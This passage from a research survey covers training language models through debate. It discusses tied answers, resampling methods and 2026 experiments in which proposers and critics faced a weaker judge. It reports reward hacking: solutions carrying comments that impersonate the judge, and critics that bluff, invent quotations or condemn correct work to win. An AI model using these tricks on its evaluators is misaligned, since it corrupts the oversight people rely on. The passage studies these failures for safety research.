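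Other systems try to avoid sampling zero-variance groups. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts the model's chance of success on each candidate problem and keeps the problems with intermediate chances. *LEEPS* (2026) also selects problems before sampling, but deliberately includes some whose usefulness is uncertain. *Prompt replay* (2026) stores problems that recently produced a strong signal and mixes them with new ones. Replaying these problems greatly reduced the number of zero-variance groups and improved accuracy sooner, but accuracy eventually levelled off and the ordinary method caught up.

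The last result fits the earlier calculation about moving on to a new question after a tie. Choosing questions that are likely to produce a training signal saves time, but it doesn't help find right answers to the questions that are skipped. A debate system could likewise use earlier ties to predict which questions will produce disagreement. It would then neglect its most one-sided questions even more than if it moved on after each tie, because it would seldom sample them at all.

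### Spending more answers on hard questions

Some systems without an opponent also redraw answers, sampling the same problem until they have both a right and a wrong answer. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* describes dynamic sampling this way, although the procedure published in *DAPO* draws other problems instead. If the model is right with probability p, sampling one problem until both kinds of answer appear takes 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1 answers on average, which is about 10 when p is 10% and about 100 when p is 1%. A two-answer debate that keeps one debater's answer and redraws the other's takes the same number on average.

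Reinforce-Ada, described earlier, limits this computation by giving hard questions more samples only up to a point. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples answers in stages and stops once one is correct. If no stage produces a correct answer, it replaces one wrong answer with a correct one that the model gave to the same problem earlier in training, if one exists.

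Reusing old answers would suit debate because it would protect a good answer that was becoming rare. Designers could save answers that had won debates and later use them against the model's usual answer. The saved answers would come from earlier versions of the policy, so this raises the same weighting questions as importance sampling. Without an answer key, designers might also save answers that had won only by fooling the judge.

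*Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the temperature on problems that have stopped producing a signal, then samples them again. Average and majority-vote accuracy both improved on several mathematics benchmarks. These results are encouraging for resampling at a higher temperature, at least where the model can still produce useful alternatives.

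A model may find a rare correct answer and still learn little from it. *Learning from Hard Prompts* argues that after dynamic sampling, updates on hard problems amplify wrong answers more than right ones, and proposes a larger advantage for rare correct answers. Debate training could similarly give extra weight to a rare answer that wins. But this would also magnify the judge's mistakes, whereas a checker ensures that the extra weight goes to a correct answer.

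It is hard to decide how long to keep searching. *The Invisible Leash* calculates that if 8,192 samples contain no correct answer, the true chance that a sample is correct could still be as high as 0.037%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, two copies of the model would debate a right answer against a wrong one about once in 1,370 pairs, if there were only one wrong answer. That takes many samples but is feasible for an important question. However, the 8,192 failures are equally consistent with a model that will never find the answer.

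### Learning from a group that has tied

Some methods look for a signal in the tied group itself instead of skipping it or sampling again. *No Prompt Left Behind*, an ICLR 2026 paper listed in the references of *Where Groups Split* (2026), proposes learning from zero-variance groups by using entropy to shape their advantages. Such a group is usable because of the checker's verdict. When four samples all fail, the checker has still established that they are wrong, and training against a fixed baseline would make them less likely.

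*Single-stream Policy Optimization* draws one answer per problem instead of a group, and uses a running estimate of the model's success rate on that problem as the baseline. It also saves samples by giving less priority to problems that the model nearly always or almost never solves. Changing the baseline would not help a symmetric debate in the same way, because its rewards already average to zero and a verdict between two identical wrong answers contains no evidence that they are wrong. The method would suit the proposer-critic design better, since that design doesn't need a second answer.

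Scoring intermediate steps can provide another signal. *TRCA* (2026) trains AI agents on long tasks and scores each step as well as the final outcome. If all attempts in a group fail, their outcomes can't be used to compare them, but their step scores can. The nearest equivalent in debate is to reward individual arguments after a tie. The model would still get practice at arguing, but comparing two arguments for Bali would not show whether it should have answered Alaska.

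A bonus for rare answers carries over more easily, because it depends on the answers, not their rewards. Song and colleagues add a bonus of 1/√N for an answer the model has given N times to the same problem. An answer seen once earns 1, and one seen 100 times earns 0.1. A program recognises equivalent mathematical answers, so rewriting 1/2 as 0.5 earns nothing extra. The bonus therefore rewards variety in meaning, which an ordinary entropy bonus does not.

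The simple bonus helped the models solve more training problems but didn't consistently improve their results on new ones. Song and colleagues suspected that it encouraged the models to repeat known wrong answers too often. They therefore subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, for example, answers seen more than four times received a penalty. This version outperformed ordinary GRPO on nearly all their measures, although one of the two models was at first less accurate on a single attempt.

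Two details make the method harder to use in debate. It switches the bonus off when every answer in a group is correct, to avoid pushing the model away from a solved problem, but when debaters agree, a debate designer can't tell whether they are right or share a misconception. The method also depends on a short list of possible answers. On the mathematics problems, the models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per problem on average, but answers to an open question about policy or travel could differ in many more ways.

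### A judge in place of the checker

All the methods that reward correct answers rely on a checker that can't be persuaded. A debate judge makes mistakes, and Wilson and colleagues provide some evidence about which mistakes do the most damage. Using one set of sampled answers, they changed some of the checker's rewards and compared the resulting training direction with the original. In this comparison, 1 means the same direction, 0 means an unrelated one, and a negative value means that training moves away from what the checker would reward.

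| Rewards changed | Changed at random | Changed by a rule based on length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The values slightly above 1 are sampling error. The length rule changed the rewards of the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, so its errors pushed in the same direction on every problem. Random errors largely cancelled out across problems, and even a high rate of them did not change the overall direction.

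A judge who is occasionally careless should therefore do little harm in a large batch, but one with a consistent weakness, such as trusting the more confident debater, could mislead training at a much lower error rate. Not every consistent preference is so harmful, since in the same comparison a reward model (a network trained to predict which responses people prefer) scored 0.98 despite strongly correlated errors.

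The errors in these tests were fixed in advance, whereas debaters learn from the judge's verdicts and may get better at exploiting its mistakes. Small differences can also accumulate without such exploitation. Rewarding the majority answer gave almost exactly the same initial direction as the checker, with a value of about 1.00, but the results diverged during training. Both models started at 74.7% accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems, measured by the most common of 64 sampled answers. After 20 steps, the model trained with the checker reached 84.5% and the model trained on majority votes reached 77.2%.

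## What experiments with debate have shown

In 2026, two teams used reinforcement learning to train language models in debates where nobody assigned the answers. Wells and colleagues did this in MATS, a research training programme. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did it at Google DeepMind and reported the work in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Both teams had one copy of the model propose a solution and another criticise it, so neither trained symmetric debaters. Wells and colleagues chose this design because of ties.

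### Debaters who propose the same solution

Wells and colleagues found that when two debaters each proposed a solution, the solutions were often essentially the same. The debaters then agreed, if the rules let them, or argued about details that had little to do with the question.

This is the most direct evidence that ties occur in practice, but the team did not report how often they occurred or whether the shared solutions were correct. Shah had expected debaters to agree once they had mostly learned the right answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues say the debater in the team's main experiment could already solve most of the competition problems used. If the ties were on similar problems, most of the shared solutions were probably correct, and ties on correct solutions do little harm.

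Elasky and Nakasako's figures allow a rough estimate of how often one debater is right and the other wrong on harder questions. Both of their GPT-5-mini debaters were correct in 82% of programming rounds and in 44% of rounds on ARC-AGI, the set of visual puzzles. Elsewhere they report that the debaters succeeded on up to about 84% of the programs and 48% of the puzzles. If these higher figures are the accuracy of a single debater, exactly one debater was right in only about 4% of programming rounds and 8% of puzzle rounds, and both were wrong on nearly half of the puzzles. That would support Demski's worry, since even a model that fails half the time would rarely produce a debate between a right answer and a wrong one. The estimate is fragile, because changing either figure by one percentage point would move it by two.

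Elasky and Nakasako's rules allow the judge to declare both debaters losers. In principle, this could give ties a training signal, because penalising both debaters would make a shared wrong answer less likely. It works only if the judge recognises that both are wrong.

When both programs were wrong, the judge, the smaller GPT-5-nano, gave correct verdicts only 11% of the time after a debate, compared with 62% after *consultancy*, in which each model argues for its own solution without an opponent's replies. Across all the programming rounds, the judge accepted 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, 39% after consultancy and 30% when it saw only the programs. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when two confident debaters answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that one of them must be right. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael had asked how to choose between two wrong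 answers in a way that improves the model, but after a debate the judge here usually failed at the earlier step of noticing that an answer was wrong.

Some of the programs labeled wrong may have been right. Of the original 1,140 tasks, 171 had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. Elasky and Nakasako repaired the set but later stopped using it because its labels were unreliable, as they explain in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. Bad labels would lower the judge's score in every format, though, so they don't easily explain the large gap between debate and consultancy.

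### Training on comparisons between two solutions

A side experiment at Google DeepMind was the closest either 2026 team came to training a symmetric debate game, though it left out the arguments. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues showed a judge two solutions that the model had written separately to the same mathematics problem. The solution the judge picked as better received a reward of 1, and the other received 0.

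Kenton, Janzer and colleagues hoped that when a judge compared two solutions, a correct one would make it harder for a wrong one to fool the judge. Instead, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time. They explain that comparisons efficiently train a model towards what the judge prefers, and that the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

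Ties may have contributed, although the paper doesn't discuss this. The model was right about 65% of the time at the start of training, so two independent solutions would both be right in at least 42% of pairs, and more if some problems were easier than others. In those pairs the judge still had to choose a winner, but the solutions differed only in style and presentation. Those verdicts would train the model's wording, as in the earlier example of "Bali" and "Definitely Bali".

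This was a preliminary experiment, and the debaters had no chance to point out each other's mistakes. The same team also tried allowing draws, but reports only that these debates did about as well as training without a critic, or worse. The team doesn't say what counted as a draw or how many there were.

### Training a proposer against a critic

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open language model, on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the debates. In the longer version of their game, the proposer gives a solution, the critic responds, the proposer replies, and the critic speaks last before the judge assesses the solution. Each training step used 64 questions with eight debates on each, and the algorithm compared proposers only with other proposers on the same question, and critics only with other critics.

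The team compared debate with two ways of training a proposer alone. They expected training with an answer key to give the best results, and training on the judge's opinion of the solution, with no critic, to give the worst. Accuracy on new problems rose in every case, and with the Llama judge, debate finished between the two baselines, as predicted. When Qwen3-30B was also the judge, the methods were hard to tell apart because this judge could recognise correct solutions almost perfectly before training.

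Wells and colleagues used one random seed and spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for the judge without a critic. They therefore treat these results as a sign that debate training can work, not as a fair ranking of methods.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran a larger experiment with harder problems, similar to those in the AIME competition. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If it voted to accept the solution six times, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

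To train both roles, the algorithm picked one turn of the debate at random, kept everything before it fixed, and sampled several responses from that point. If it picked the first turn, the model wrote several solutions to one problem, and each solution then received its own critique and verdict. If it picked the second turn, the model wrote several critiques of one solution. This scheme still needs a right answer among the sampled solutions.

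Kenton, Janzer and colleagues present the lack of assigned sides as a difference from earlier work. They don't say why they chose a proposer and a critic rather than two proposers, so their choice isn't evidence that they ran into ties.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
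| Checked answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and checked answers. The team's statistical model gives a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but the team warns that this figure is overconfident because the model treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

The results after the peak matter more, because designers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward continued to rise. The model had learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge's verdicts remained about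 as informative as before.

The critic slowed training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower to keep the two roles stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solutions. If most pairs of solutions tie, this is still a small loss compared with the debates that a symmetric game would waste.

### Critics who exploit the judge

Both teams found that a critic can learn to win without finding mistakes. In Wells and colleagues' longer game, the Llama judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. Sometimes it agreed at first that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge also began to reject correct solutions, but more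 slowly.

Even so, the proposer's accuracy kept rising. This is possible because training depends on differences between rewards. If the judge rejects 90% of correct solutions and 98% of wrong ones, correct solutions are still accepted more often (10% compared with 2%), so training favours them.

However, the signal becomes much weaker. If the judge gave a single verdict on each solution in a group of four correct and four wrong ones, it would reject all eight about 61% of the time, producing another zero-variance group. A critic that always wins can therefore leave the proposer without a training signal even when its solutions differ in correctness.

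In preliminary experiments by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, critiques without a length limit grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer arguments. The team then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones. All three limits stopped the critic from dominating, although at 150 words it became more aggressive and occasionally won too often. The limits also prevent a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. The team thinks players trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

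Telling the critic to be honest did not change how it behaved after training. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer, while another told it to find the strongest evidence against the solution. Critics with either prompt conceded often at first and rarely later, because the reward went to whichever player persuaded the judge. Many of their criticisms were genuine, such as pointing out a skipped step, but others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

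A rebuttal can help if the judge is weak. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also tested a judge that had to answer in fewer than 50 words without reasoning first. Against this judge, the critic bluffed, invented quotations and claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. When the proposer could reply, the judge's decisions were more robust, and its final accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a single critique. A rebuttal gave no advantage with the normal judge.

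Wells and colleagues attribute the bad critiques to the critic's incentive to reject every solution and to its having the last word. They suggest penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides give their closing statements simultaneously. They had not tested whether these changes would solve the problem or only make it subtler. The critics at Google DeepMind had the same incentive, and in the main experiment they also had the last word, yet the judge's accuracy remained stable. The word limits, the harder problems or the more capable models may explain this.

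It may also be easier to train a critic to attack than to persuade a judge of the truth. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used an answer key to train a critic on solutions from a fixed model. When they rewarded the critic for judging the solutions correctly, it learned well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether for or against the solution, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. This is a problem for the proposal to let critics agree, because a critic that can identify the correct verdict may still have difficulty earning a reward for it.

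### Whether the critic has to learn

The case for self-play assumes that the critic must improve along with the proposer. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 using *best-of-N*, which samples N outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, instead of training any weights. For each question, they sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took more than 50,000 calls to the debater and cost about $500. They could then make either player stronger by letting it choose from more of its samples.

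The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the questions covered programming, ARC-AGI puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. On the programming questions, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best, with no critic, raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but letting the critic choose its most damaging critique instead of giving an ordinary one made almost no difference to accuracy. Rebuttals helped on programming and puzzles but did harm on proofs, and choosing the strongest rebuttals again made little difference. In a follow-up analysis posted with the results, averaging the verdicts over several critiques helped considerably, while selecting the harshest critiques helped little.

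Kenton, Janzer and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary experiments, debates with a fixed critic did no better than training with the judge alone, so they consider it essential to train the critic together with the proposer. Their runs lasted long enough for the proposer to learn tricks that work on many questions, which can't happen with best-of-N because it handles each question separately. A fixed critic might be good enough at first but fail once the proposer learns to get past it. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that its proposers may not have been strong enough yet for a better critic to matter.

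Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied untrained critics that could agree or disagree with the solution. They measured how well a weaker judge told right solutions from wrong ones, using macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to both kinds. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of debater and judge and had no effect for the other two. Most of the improvement came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. Rebuttals after the critic's first statement added nothing.

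The critics came from the same models as the proposers, so they could have shared the proposers' misconceptions. To some extent they did, since most of their errors were in approving wrong solutions. But the models were much better at checking than at solving: they solved 60% to 74% of the problems and correctly assessed 76% to 91% of the solutions. A proposer-critic debate can therefore often detect a mistake that two symmetric debaters would both make.

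Debate helped only when the critic was a better assessor than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims. Neither condition held when OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B judged the larger gpt-oss-120B. The judge had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% in debate, where it began to summarise the critic instead. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and that better verdicts may not lead to better answers after training.

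These results are more favourable than those Elasky and Nakasako reported three months earlier. There, debate gave worse verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better ones in only one. Showing the judge the solutions without any arguments usually worked as well or better. The later paper used stronger models and different problems, so the improvement may not be due to using a critic instead of a second proposer. The earlier work also tested a critic, and the one comparison in which debate beat consultancy came from that format, on the puzzles, when each debater could choose the best of four speeches.

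### Starting with few right answers

In one experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues instructed the proposer to give a convincing solution with a wrong final answer, then trained it with the usual rewards. Accuracy began much lower than in the main experiment but reached a similar peak, both with and without a critic.

The model probably learned to ignore the instruction. It could already solve many of the problems, and the team suggests that solving them was easier than defending a wrong answer. Every win for a correct solution, on any question, could weaken the habit of following the instruction. So the experiment shows that debate training can correct widespread wrong answers with a common cause, but it doesn't show how long correcting an isolated misconception would take.

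The same team found signs that tricks for fooling the judge spread between questions more easily than mathematical skill. When they trained on a fifth of the data, the model rewarded using an answer key did well on its training problems but much worse on new ones. The gap was smaller for the model rewarded by the judge. The team attributes this to the judge making similar mistakes on many questions, whereas each mathematics problem may need a different method. A model could then learn to exploit the judge on a question long before it finds the right answer.

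Arcadia Alignment's experiments left out the hardest questions. For its main results, the group kept only questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts. A second set contained questions that the model had answered correctly at least once in 50 attempts. These filters made sense for a study of how selection changes accuracy, because no selection method can choose an answer that isn't in the pool, but they mean that the experiments don't test the search for rare right answers.

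The group also had to deal with ties between scores. Its judge answers yes or no, so if it gave five verdicts on each solution, many solutions might receive five votes out of five, and best-of-N could not rank them. The researchers instead used the probability the judge assigned to "yes", which gives a finer score. Designers who train on a judge's votes could use the same method to recover some differences between rewards, though it would not help when the answers themselves are identical.

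### Studies with assigned positions

Earlier experiments mostly avoided ties by telling the debaters what to defend. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Anthropic, 2023) describes debates about reading-comprehension questions on short stories, taken from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. The researchers trained the judge on questions with known answers, and the debaters had to defend an incorrect answer half the time.

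*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used the same dataset and also assigned the debaters their answers. It made the debaters more persuasive by selecting and revising their arguments instead of training them. Human judges who had not read the stories chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. Language model judges were correct 76%, 54% and 48% of the time, respectively.

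*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained its debaters with a version of direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one of two outputs over the other. It measured each debater's skill by how often that debater beat versions from other stages of training. The judge's accuracy rose as the debaters improved.

All three projects measured whether a judge can choose between two given answers, not whether training improves a model's own answers. Michael said in his talk that the experiments had shown that a supervisor can become more accurate, but that the aim is to make the trained models more accurate.

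The judges also couldn't read the text the debaters could quote, which gave debate an advantage unrelated to arguing. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues added tasks without hidden information, including mathematics and programming. Debate still beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer. Elasky and colleagues object that this makes consultancy look worse than it is, because a consultant who could choose would usually defend the right answer. Their test of *open debate*, described earlier, involved no training.

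Another practical problem with assigned positions is that models may argue badly for wrong answers. Researchers at New York University asked people with no programming experience to judge debates about what a piece of code would output. They dropped the project after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus did not argue well enough for wrong answers to easy questions. The right answer may then win because the opposition is weak, and by a larger margin than it would against a determined debater.

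Reinforcement learning might change this, though not reliably. The proposers that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues instructed to give wrong answers were also clumsy at first, and one wrote in its visible solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training led them to give correct answers rather than to lie better. But a critic instructed to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing it. The results differed because the proposers could win more easily by solving the problem, whereas the critic won by getting solutions rejected.

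### Remedies that nobody has tested in debate

No published experiment appears to have compared debate training that keeps ties in a symmetric game with training that uses any of Shah's remedies: discarding ties, redrawing the answers, or using importance sampling to choose pairs that differ. Nor does any appear to have tested an entropy bonus on the debaters' answers. Wells and colleagues used importance weights, but only for the usual correction in language-model training. The evidence for these remedies in debate therefore consists of the mathematics and results from models trained without an opponent.

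A basic test, with four versions of the game and three runs of each, would cost about $3,000, which is inexpensive by the standards of the field. This assumes about $250 per run, which is what Wells and colleagues estimate they spent on one run of 100 steps with 512 debates each. Larger models or longer debates could easily cost ten times as much. On problems with an answer key, researchers could record how often the two debaters' answers match, how often the shared answer is wrong, and whether discarding ties improves accuracy for the same amount of computing.

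Researchers would need to choose the problems carefully, because they would learn little about the remedies if the model solved nearly all the problems or none. Wells and colleagues have had trouble finding suitable datasets, because developers have already trained their models to do well on many of the datasets that have reliable answers. The team has nevertheless begun to explore debates that compare two proposals.
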